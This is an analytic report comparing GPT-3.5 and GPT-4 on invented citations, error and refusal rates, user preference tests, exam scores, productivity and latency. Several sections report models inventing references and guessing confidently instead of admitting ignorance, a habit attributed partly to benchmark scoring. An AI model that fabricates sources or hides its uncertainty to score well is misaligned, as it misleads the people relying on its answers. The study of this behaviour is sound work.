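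*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found a much larger improvement in how often GPT-4 invented references. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had each model write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year university courses, including the purpose of Stonehenge and the economic effects of Brexit. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. They searched library catalogues, databases and publishers' websites for all 636 references in the papers.

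Of GPT-3.5's 222 references, 55% did not exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's 414. The rate for journal articles fell from 73% to 18%. The rate for book chapters was 70% for both models, though they cited only 33 chapters between them. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained errors, such as a wrong year or page number. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references were both real and free of such errors, compared with 62% of GPT-4's.

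Because GPT-4 also listed nearly twice as many references per paper, the average number of invented references per paper fell by only 39%, from 2.9 with GPT-3.5 to 1.8 with GPT-4, even though the rate per reference fell by two-thirds. A student would have found GPT-4's list much more useful but would still have had to check every entry.

*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap. The researchers gave each model the inclusion criteria from 11 published reviews of trials on shoulder injuries and asked it for trials that met them. They counted a reference as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 invented 55 of 139 references (39.6%) and GPT-4 invented 34 of 119 (28.6%).

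Chelli and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference (P < .001), but that test also included Google's Bard, which invented 91% of its references. A standard chi-squared test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Most of the real references were not in the original reviews, which included only 13 of GPT-3.5's and 16 of GPT-4's.

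Exam questions produced fewer hallucinations. *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compared chatbots on the University of Antwerp's medical licence exam and found hallucinations in 15% of ChatGPT's answers and 7% of GPT-4's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Microsoft's free Bing chatbot also had 7%. The count included reasoning errors, such as when ChatGPT correctly gave the risk of Down syndrome for a 40-year-old mother's child as 1 in 100 but then called that 10%.

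### Why the improvement depended on the question

| What the researchers counted | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Difference in points | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on OpenAI's private test (calculated above) | 52.5% | 33.5% | 19 | 36% |
| Wrong answers to HotpotQA questions | 35% | 25.5% | 9.5 | 27% |
| Factual errors on the same questions | 23% | 18.5% | 4.5 | 20% |
| Invented references in student-style papers | 55% | 18% | 37 | 67% |
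| Invented references to shoulder trials | 39.6% | 28.6% | 11 | 28% |
| Hallucinations in medical exam answers | 15% | 7% | 8 | 53% |

These studies defined errors differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, GPT-4's advantage was greatest on topics that many people had written about, and smaller when the answer was an obscure fact or a specialised trial.

Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Most people's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by seeing them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong right after pre-training. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect that there are many more to see. Similarly, a large share of facts that appear only once suggests that many others don't appear at all. Einstein's birthday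 appears so often that models rarely get it wrong.

The general result behind this is that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model fails to tell valid statements from errors in an even mix of the two. |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| is the number of wrong ones. A birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny. δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. For a birthday it has never seen, the model can do little better than chance, so the misclassification rate is close to one half and the error rate is close to 100%.

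A more capable model can do better when there is a pattern to learn or the facts come up often, but greater ability does not help it work out a fact like a stranger's birthday. This explanation fits the 40 gaps in GPT-3.5's knowledge and the modest improvement on shoulder trials, but it is only plausible, because none of these comparisons varied how obscure the questions were while keeping everything else the same.

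The formula also allows a model to avoid the errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know the answer, but the model then loses the calibration it gained from pre-training.

### Fewer refusals, less visible errors

GPT-4 rarely avoided answering in the tests that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) describe in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They classified responses from 32 models as correct, incorrect or avoidant. In an avoidant response, the model refused, hedged or produced something that was not an answer. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and estimated how hard people would find it.

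GPT-3.5 avoided slightly more questions than the model before it, but the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 avoided almost none. GPT-4 gave more correct answers than GPT-3.5, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty.

A model can become more accurate and less trustworthy at the same time. In an invented example, an older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, declines 30 and gets 20 wrong. A newer one answers 70 correctly, declines 2 and gets 28 wrong. Of the questions the older model doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to 40% (20 of 50) and declines the rest. The newer model gives a wrong answer to 93% (28 of 30).

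People often accepted the models' wrong answers as correct, even on questions that people recognise as hard. Zhou and colleagues tested this by showing participants some of the answers and asking whether each was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or whether they were unsure. Participants caught errors fairly reliably only in easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check.

Some of this argument applies less well to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than the paper's title suggests. The biggest fall in avoidance came earlier, between OpenAI's raw models of 2020, which often produced text that didn't answer the question, and the versions it trained to follow instructions. Losing that kind of avoidance is hardly a loss of honesty. Most of the participants also weren't experts, and few ChatGPT users needed to add 100-digit numbers. Still, GPT-4 was less likely than GPT-3.5 to avoid answering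 when it lacked the answer.

A lower error rate can make the remaining errors harder to notice. Suppose a user checks two random references from those that Walters and Wilder counted. The chance of finding at least one invention is about 80% at GPT-3.5's rate and about 33% at GPT-4's. Yet a list of ten references from GPT-4 would still contain at least one invention about 86% of the time, if each reference were independent of the others. The invented articles also looked plausible, because 98% of them were attributed to real journals for both models.

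### Why models guess

RLHF could in principle teach a model to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that developers' own tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns a tenth of a point on average and declining earns nothing, so always guessing gives the best expected score. Developers who choose the version with the best scores will tend to choose one that guesses.

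Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the study reward correct answers but give no credit for admitting ignorance. On SWE-bench, for example, a model that admits it cannot fix a bug scores no better than one that submits a broken patch. Most of the benchmarks OpenAI used to present GPT-4, including HumanEval and MMLU, are graded the same way.

They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the rule in advance. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), then guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer "I don't know".

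The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. Human raters may prefer a confident answer to one that admits ignorance, and RLHF would then encourage guessing even if the scoring changed on every benchmark. The researchers also didn't compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, so their account does more to explain why both models guessed than to explain the difference between them.

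Some newer tests measure guessing separately. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports a model's accuracy along with its "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

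## How visible was the difference in everyday use?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it wrote that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears only when a task is complex enough, but it did not say how complex. In most blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-4's answers roughly two times in three. The gap was widest on science questions and professional exams, but the two models got identical scores on some essay exams.

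### How often did people prefer GPT-4?

The best-designed comparison is OpenAI's own blind test on 5,214 real prompts, in which labellers preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. On the other 1,554 or so prompts, they either preferred GPT-3.5's answer or, if OpenAI allowed ties, rated the two equal.

The figure probably overstates the difference in light use, because OpenAI left out short and very common prompts, to which two competent models are most likely to give much the same answer. The labellers also had to guess what each user wanted, and someone who asks for a birthday poem may have tastes that no labeller could know.

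Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in April 2023, let people judge answers to their own prompts instead. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one, declares a tie, marks both as bad, or keeps chatting if the choice is unclear. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, discard any conversation that mentions a model or its maker. By January 2024, they had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

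At first they turned these votes into Elo ratings, like those that Codeforces gives its contestants. Each vote moves points from the loser to the winner, and a surprising result moves more points than an expected one. Once the ratings settle, the usual formula gives the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. The researchers later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits the same kind of curve to all the votes at once.

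*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reported a rating of 1227 for GPT-4 and 1130 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in June 2023. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, based the ratings on 42,000 votes across all the models on the site. Under the Elo formula, GPT-4's 97-point lead means it should win about 64% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo, since 1/(1 + 10^(−97/400)) ≈ 0.64. The usual version of Elo counts a tie as half a win for each side.

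This estimate changed little as more votes came in. The ratings in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) imply 66%, and those in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) imply 62%.

The direct matches between the two models show a larger gap. In the Week 2 data, GPT-4 won 79% of its matches against GPT-3.5 after LMSYS dropped the ties. Ties could explain the whole discrepancy. If a little over four in ten matches were ties, counting each as half a win would bring 79% down to about 66%. That many ties would suggest that users often saw no difference, but LMSYS did not give the number of ties in its update. The 79% may also rest on few matches. GPT-4 had played only 66 non-tied matches against Anthropic's Claude, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten points. A rating also reflects a model's results against every opponent, so it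 can miss how one particular pair compares.

### Did people who checked the facts see a bigger gap?

Chiang and colleagues also checked how well the site's visitors judged. They had two Berkeley graduate students rejudge a random sample of 160 matches between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked claims with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each match.

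The site's visitors had preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 76.3% of these matches, while the two students preferred it in 82.5% and 89.4%. Across this test and a similar one with another opponent, Chiang and colleagues estimated that visitors agreed with the students 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the students agreed with each other. They attributed most of this gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

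This fits what Walters and Wilder found about references, since an invented journal article looks real until somebody searches for it. Users who read both answers without checking them therefore probably missed part of GPT-4's advantage, and could honestly report a smaller difference than users who looked things up.

The students were not a perfect standard either. They agreed with each other on 79.4% of the matches, and with the visitors on 73.8% and 83.1%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the students to prompts with no single correct answer. The exact percentages are also for GPT-4 Turbo and may not hold for the original GPT-4, though there is no obvious reason fact-checking would have mattered less for the earlier model.

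LMSYS noticed in May 2023 that the site was poor at revealing differences on hard tasks, because visitors submitted few difficult prompts and most people could not tell which answer to a difficult question was better. LMSYS also observed that casual users were more likely to punish a refusal than a subtle mistake. All this would shrink the measured gap. But Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models, who may have asked harder questions than the average ChatGPT user.

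A test by the user-testing company Pulse Labs found a much smaller preference. It showed people answers to the same prompts side by side without naming the models, and 235 preferred GPT-4's answer while 202 preferred GPT-3.5's. If people had no real preference, we would expect an even split of 218.5 each, with a standard deviation of √(437/4), or about 10.45. The distance from an even split, measured in standard deviations, is:

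z = (235 − 218.5) / 10.45 ≈ 1.6

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time, so the result is compatible with no difference. Pulse Labs nevertheless concluded that GPT-4 was "8% better". That figure is the gap between the two shares, 53.8% and 46.2%, and does not measure how much better the answers were.

However, this result is not compatible with OpenAI's figure of 70.2%, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's share is about 49% to 58%. Chance doesn't explain the gap, so the tests must have differed in some way, such as in their prompts, judges or model versions. Pulse Labs' undated page gives few details of the method beyond the fact that the prompts covered several categories, which makes this the weakest of these comparisons. But the prompts are a likely cause of the gap, because GPT-4's lead varied a great deal from one kind of request to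 another.

### Which requests showed the difference?

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) put the questions to six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post with every sentence starting with the letter A.

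| Category | GPT-4's win rate against all other models | GPT-3.5's win rate against all other models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 76.6% | 52.8% | 23.8 |
| Humanities and social science | 72.2% | 53.8% | 18.4 |
| Extracting information from a text | 66.2% | 48.8% | 17.4 |
| Reasoning | 49.3% | 32.6% | 16.7 |
| Writing | 61.2% | 50.9% | 10.3 |
| Roleplay | 67.9% | 60.6% | 7.3 |
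| Maths | 66.1% | 63.8% | 2.3 |
| Coding | 56.3% | 55.0% | 1.3 |

The bottom two rows look odd, given that GPT-4 solved between 20% and 39% more problems on HumanEval. This is because each win rate averages a model's results against all five of the others, some of them very weak, so the direct contest between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 makes up only a fifth of either model's win rate.

Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each win 60% of their comparisons with the other four models, and GPT-4 wins 70% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5. GPT-4's average is (4 × 60 + 70)/5, or 62%, and GPT-3.5's is (4 × 60 + 30)/5, or 54%. GPT-4's 40-point lead in the direct comparison becomes an 8-point lead in the averages. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues write that GPT-4 was still significantly better than GPT-3.5 at maths and coding in direct comparisons. The overall rates were close because both models failed some of the hard questions.

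When the table shows a gap in a category, that result is more reliable than when it shows none. The table suggests that GPT-4 stood out more when explaining a scientific topic than when playing a character. But each category had only ten questions, so the exact order of the rows means little.

Follow-up requests also seem to have widened the gap. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer out of ten, and LMSYS published the averages. On the opening questions, GPT-4 scored 8.96 and GPT-3.5 scored 8.08. On the follow-ups, GPT-4 rose to 9.03 and GPT-3.5 fell to 7.81, so the difference grew from 0.88 to 1.22. Someone who asked only one question would have seen less of GPT-4's advantage than someone who kept adding instructions.

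GPT-4 was grading its own answers here, so the scores warrant caution. It gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, although Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had too little data to establish that it favoured itself. When neither side declared a tie, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs of answers, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (81%). A bias towards its own answers would also raise its scores on both turns, so it does not obviously explain why the gap grew.

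Chiang and colleagues found an even wider spread among topics. They used software to sort Chatbot Arena prompts into 600 clusters, then took 30 prompts from each of several clusters to compare the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with Llama 2, a freely available model from Meta. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% for programming games in Python, 73.3% for database queries, 66.7% for poetry, 58.3% for planning trips and 53.3% for recommending films.

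These numbers compare GPT-4 with Llama 2, so they do not measure GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. They do show that GPT-4 could be far better than another chatbot at one task and barely distinguishable from it at another. With 30 prompts per topic, the margin of error can reach 18 points, so the differences in the middle of the list may be noise. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 29 wins out of 30 at one end of the list and 16 at the other.

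One model can't do much better than another at recommending films. Most competent answers name several well-known films, and no answer is wrong in the way a crashing game is. LMSYS had similarly noted in May 2023 that even Vicuna, a much smaller free model, could match GPT-4 on the many easy questions that needed no complex reasoning or special knowledge. It suggested that a weaker, cheaper model might be enough for those.

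### What did exams show?

OpenAI's exam results follow the same pattern, with differences ranging from none to very large. The table uses OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 without image input, because most subscribers could not send it images during its first six months. Each percentile is the share of human candidates who scored lower.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 out of 5 (8th–22nd) |
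| GRE Writing | 4 out of 6 (54th) | 4 out of 6 (54th) |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 670 out of 800 (87th) | 710 out of 800 (93rd) |
| SAT Math | 590 out of 800 (70th) | 690 out of 800 (89th) |
| GRE Quantitative | 147 out of 170 (25th) | 157 out of 170 (62nd) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (40th) | 161 (83rd) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 out of 5 (0–7th) | 4 out of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 out of 400 (10th) | 298 out of 400 (90th) |

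American school pupils take AP (Advanced Placement) exams to earn university credit. OpenAI tried 15 of them, and GPT-4, using text alone, got the same grade as GPT-3.5 on 8. Both models got the top grade of 5 in art history, environmental science and psychology, but GPT-4 may still have done better, since everyone from about the 85th or 90th percentile upwards gets a 5. On the two English exams both got a 2, so GPT-4 had plenty of room to score higher.

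Essay writing is probably closer than calculus to what many people asked of ChatGPT. The English and GRE Writing results suggest that GPT-4's essays were not much better than GPT-3.5's by an examiner's standards, although grades this coarse could miss a modest improvement. On MT-Bench, people saw some difference in writing, but less than in most of the knowledge-based categories.

OpenAI's results on sommelier exams offer a test of its claim about complexity, because the subject stays the same while the difficulty rises. On theory questions for the introductory exam, GPT-3.5 scored 80% and GPT-4 scored 92%. The scores were 58% and 86% at the next level, and 46% and 77% at the advanced level, so GPT-4's lead grew from 12 points to 28 and then 31. But GPT-4 did not lead on every hard exam. Both models scored 36 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a maths competition for school pupils.

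Percentiles can make a gap look larger than it was. On a 2021 exam for plastic surgeons in training, GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 78%, according to *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023). That moved the score from the 3rd to the 97th percentile, because nearly all of the 1,255 human candidates scored between the two models. The improvement varied by topic, from 6 points on surgery of the skull and face to 37 on the hand and lower limb.

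#### The dispute over the bar exam

GPT-4's most famous percentile came from the Uniform Bar Exam, which would-be lawyers take in many American states. Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, had reported a score of 297, almost the same as OpenAI's 298. That was well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273, as ABA Journal noted in *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. People later argued about which test-takers to compare GPT-4 with, but none of them challenged the claim that it had scored enough to pass.

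In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Martínez objected that the 90th percentile figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had already failed in July, and as a group they score well below the usual candidates. Tech Brew (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 69th percentile when compared with people who took a recent July exam. Among first-time candidates, Martínez put it at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on essays, as quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024). The original researchers rejected an earlier version of this estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

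*GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, in Live Science, reported that Martínez considered first-time candidates the most accurate comparison, or those who pass if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Martínez has the better argument for anyone who wants to know how GPT-4 compared with a typical new lawyer, because a group full of people who have already failed the exam once is easy to beat.

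The objection does less to reduce GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. Both models' raw scores are unchanged, 85 points apart, and GPT-3.5's percentile would presumably also fall in a stronger group of test-takers. The jump of 80 percentile points must shrink, though, because a model at the 62nd percentile can be at most 62 points above another. GPT-4's weaker performance on essays is also consistent with its results in English and GRE Writing.

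#### When images made the difference

Some exam comparisons tested an extra feature as much as the quality of the answers. McGee and Sadler (2025) reported that GPT-3.5 scored 64%, 50% and 48% on three standard statistics exams, while GPT-4 scored 100%, 81% and 70%. GPT-4 correctly answered 35 questions that GPT-3.5 missed, and missed 6 that GPT-3.5 got right.

However, 30 of the questions asked about an image, such as a chart. GPT-3.5 could not read images and got all 30 wrong, while GPT-4 got 20 right. Of the remaining questions, GPT-4 alone got 15 right and GPT-3.5 alone got 6 right. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. These counts are approximate, because McGee and Sadler's totals add up to 93 questions, but the exams contained only 87.

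Students who pasted in charts would have found GPT-4 far better than GPT-3.5. The difference would have been smaller for text questions, and a student might have needed to ask several dozen to be sure of it.

### Did a stronger model help people work better?

People usually correct a chatbot's answer, shorten it or combine it with their own work, so a difference between two models' answers may not appear in the finished product. The Yale economist Ali Merali tested this in two experiments that randomly assigned professionals to one of 13 models or to none. Merali measured how results changed with the amount of computing used to train the model, but did not publish a separate comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

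In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali had 300 professional translators work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They took about ten minutes per text without AI and about seven minutes with it. With each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model, they worked 12.3% faster, and the grades other professional translators gave their work rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

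OpenAI never disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so nobody can calculate the model's exact advantage from this trend. By Merali's estimates, a tenfold increase in computing power roughly separates the early ChatGPT model from the largest models in the experiment. That increase saved a translator about 50 seconds per text, compared with about three minutes from using any AI model at all. The extra saving adds up over a working week but would be hard to notice on a single text.

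The benefit also depended heavily on the translator. Merali split the participants by how quickly they had finished a first text without AI. Each tenfold increase cut the time by 21.1% for the slower half but only 4.9% for the faster half, a reduction too small to distinguish from no effect. Two translators could therefore have compared the same two models on the same text and reached opposite but correct conclusions about whether the stronger one was worth having for their own work.

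In the 2025 follow-up experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as analysing test results or revising a report. Merali's second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), reports that each year of progress in AI models cut the time needed by about 8%.

This 8% is weak evidence about the difference between successive models. Merali measured progress by a model's release date, in months from November 2022, and gave the group without AI a value of zero. The trend therefore mixes the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model. Among AI users only, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 6% time saving, but the estimate was so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31).

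On analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had experts grade the quality of answers the models produced alone. Those grades rose by about half a point out of seven for each tenfold increase in computing, and the best models averaged more than 6. People working without AI averaged 3.52. People working with AI averaged about 4.35, with no detectable difference between those using weak and strong models. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

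Merali concludes that users limit what they get out of better models. That is plausible, but the participants may also have had little reason to perfect their work, or may have used the model for only part of each task. The translators' grades did rise with stronger models, perhaps because a translator can keep most of a good draft, while a consultant is more likely to rewrite it. If someone reworked every answer heavily, GPT-4 could have written a clearly better first draft than GPT-3.5 without changing the final document much.

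## How much slower and more expensive was GPT-4?

In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 took up to three times as long as GPT-3.5 to write an answer, and OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for it. ChatGPT Plus subscribers paid a flat fee but could send GPT-4 only a limited number of messages every few hours.

### Why a larger model writes more slowly

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips running the model have to read its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from memory. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it limits how fast the model can write.

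For a single chip and short prompts, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, and B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second. The second quantity is the arithmetic time, where b is the number of requests the chip handles at once and C is the number of operations it can do per second. Both quantities are proportional to N, so a model with twice as many weights takes twice as long per token on the same chip.

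A company can run a language model faster by splitting it among many chips, each of which reads only its own part. But the chips then have to exchange results at every layer, and past a certain number of chips this takes more time than the split saves. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, running at the highest possible speed costs about three times as much per token as running as cheaply as possible. GPT-4's speed therefore depended partly on how much OpenAI chose to spend, and nobody can work out GPT-4's size from its speed alone.

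A model processes a prompt much faster than it writes an answer, because it can process all of the prompt's tokens together. *Inference Arithmetic* gives the example of a model with about 70 billion weights that serves 64 users at once. The model takes 36.6 milliseconds to process a 1,024-token prompt, then 12.75 milliseconds to write each token of the answer. A 1,024-token answer takes 13.1 seconds, almost all of it spent writing.

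*Speeding up LLM responses*, by the machine-learning engineer Taivo Pungas, describes response time as a fixed delay plus a constant time per token of the answer. The fixed delay covers the network, any queue and the processing of the prompt. For a 500-token answer from GPT-4, Pungas put the delay at about 1 second and the writing time at about 47 seconds. Developers who wanted faster responses therefore had to ask for shorter ones. According to OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, halving the answer can roughly halve the wait, while halving the prompt may shorten it by only 1–5%.

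ChatGPT showed each word as the model wrote it, so users could start reading long before the answer was finished. GPT-4's slowness mattered less to people reading along than to people who needed a complete function before they could run it.

### How long people waited in 2023

Three developers timed both models through the API in spring 2023.

| Measurement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
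| Time per token, May | 73 ms | 196 ms | 2.7 |
| Average response on CoCalc, about March | 10.3 s | 30.7 s | 3.0 |
| Average response on CoCalc, about seven weeks later | 22.5 s | 64.2 s | 2.9 |
| Website chatbot, first question, May | 8.8 s | 26.5 s | 3.0 |
| Website chatbot, second question, May | 20.4 s | 33.6 s | 1.6 |
| Website chatbot, third question, May | 8.7 s | 24.3 s | 2.8 |

The first row comes from another test by Pungas, which Best of AI's *GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 response times* summarises. Pungas sent requests from Estonia and estimated the time per token by fitting a straight line to the response times. At 196 milliseconds per token, GPT-4 wrote about 230 words a minute, roughly as fast as many adults read, while GPT-3.5 wrote about 620. Someone reading a GPT-4 answer as it appeared would have lost little time, but someone who only wanted the last line of a 500-token answer would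 have waited about 98 seconds, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5.

In the same test, GPT-3.5 took only 34 milliseconds per token on Microsoft's Azure service, less than half its time on OpenAI's own API. Speed could therefore depend almost as much on the hosting service as on the model.

The website chatbot figures come from only three questions, tested in Hansen's *GPT3.5-Turbo Versus GPT4* (2023). GPT-3.5 fell furthest behind GPT-4 on the second question, where it added an unrequested paragraph about the benefits of having a chatbot. Hansen judged GPT-4's answers better on all three but "not worth it" for 95% of the company's uses, because visitors might leave the site before a 30-second answer appeared.

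#### How much did server load matter?

At CoCalc, an online computing service, response times for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than doubled in about seven weeks, although the average number of tokens had not changed. GPT-4 stayed about three times slower than GPT-3.5, but the extra wait grew from 20 seconds to 42. These figures come from a developer who logged every request CoCalc sent to the two models and posted on the forum Hacker News as williamstein, in *What is going on regarding quality of service for API access*.

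Heavy demand is the likely cause, and Erdil's formula shows how it can slow a model down. A chip reads the weights once for all the requests in a batch, so it can take on more requests without slowing down until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. After that, each extra request slows all the others unless the company adds machines. GPT for Work's *OpenAI API response time tracker*, which timed the models every ten minutes from three locations, advised users to try again outside peak hours.

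Some developers suspected that OpenAI was slowing the API on purpose. In the forum thread *We proved the API is intentionally slow*, one developer reported running 20 coding prompts through the API and the ChatGPT website at the same time. The API took 4.5 times as long on average, though the post did not name the model. An OpenAI employee denied any deliberate slowing when closing the thread. The employee said that the API ran on a different set-up from ChatGPT and that shared servers made the API slower and less predictable.

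The API timings may therefore overstate how long ChatGPT users waited, and the ratio between the two models' times is probably a better guide than the times themselves. Subscribers also had some protection from heavy traffic. On four mornings in July 2023, ChatGPT was slow or unavailable to free users for 20 minutes to 2 hours, while Plus users were mostly unaffected, according to OpenAI's *Degraded performance for ChatGPT* (2023).

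### When did the slower model save time?

A slower model can still save time if it gets more answers right. Suppose GPT-3.5 answers in 10 seconds and GPT-4 in 30, a ratio close to most of the measured ones. Suppose also that the models succeed at the rates OpenAI reported on HumanEval, 0.48 and 0.67, and that the user spends c seconds checking each answer and asks again if it is wrong.

If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, the user needs 1/p attempts on average. The expected time to a correct answer is (10 + c)/0.48 seconds with GPT-3.5 and (30 + c)/0.67 seconds with GPT-4. These times are equal when c is about 40.5 seconds.

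| Time to check each answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 42 s | 60 s |
| 40 seconds | 104 s | 104 s |
| 2 minutes | 271 s | 224 s |
| 5 minutes | 646 s | 493 s |

A programmer who could see at a glance whether a command worked would have been better off with GPT-3.5, but if checking meant running tests or reading through the code, the programmer would have finished sooner with GPT-4, because it succeeded more often and so needed fewer checks.

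The break-even point depends heavily on the success rates. With the scores on the stricter version of HumanEval (63.4% and 76.2%), it rises to 89 seconds. With the scores on LeetCode's easy problems (29% and 76%), it drops below 3 seconds, so GPT-4 is the better choice almost regardless of how long checking takes.

#### What if trying again doesn't help?

The calculation assumes that retries are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, but this is often false. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it again. *OpenAI doubles GPT-4 messages for ChatGPT Plus users*, an article on the German technology site The Decoder, reports that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 made the same mistake in interpreting a message every time the site regenerated the answer.

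Liu and colleagues' HumanEval results show the same problem on a larger scale. Allowing ten attempts per problem instead of one raised GPT-3.5's score only from 73.2% to 88.6%. If every attempt had an independent 73.2% chance of success on every problem, the score would have risen to almost 100%.

At the other extreme, each model either always solves a given problem or never does, so asking again doesn't help. If the user writes the code by hand after one failure, GPT-4 takes 20 seconds longer per problem but saves the user from writing the code in 19 more cases out of 100. It therefore saves time on average if writing the code takes more than 20/0.19, or about 105 seconds. Checking time makes no difference, because the user checks one answer with either model.

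Real use was somewhere in between. People could give the model a better chance on its second attempt by pasting in an error message, or they could miss an error and accept a wrong answer. Neither calculation includes these possibilities.

### How many messages could subscribers send?

Retries also counted toward the limit on messages. OpenAI warned at launch that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". The first cap was 100 messages every four hours, and OpenAI soon cut it to 25 every three hours. In *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, subscribers complained about the cut and quoted a notice to expect an even lower cap the following week.

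In July 2023, OpenAI doubled GPT-4's cap to 50 messages, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Increases GPT-4 Message Cap To 50 For ChatGPT Plus Users* (2023). OpenAI later lowered it to 40. An OpenAI employee confirmed that figure in *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4* and blamed a shortage of computing power. By the time of the thread *GPT-4 Usage Limits on Plus Plan*, Plus subscribers could send 80 messages to GPT-4o.

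| Period | Cap | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, March 2023 | 100 every 4 hours | 25 |
| Spring 2023 | 25 every 3 hours | 8 |
| From July 2023 | 50 every 3 hours | 17 |
| Later GPT-4 cap | 40 every 3 hours | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 80 every 3 hours | 27 |

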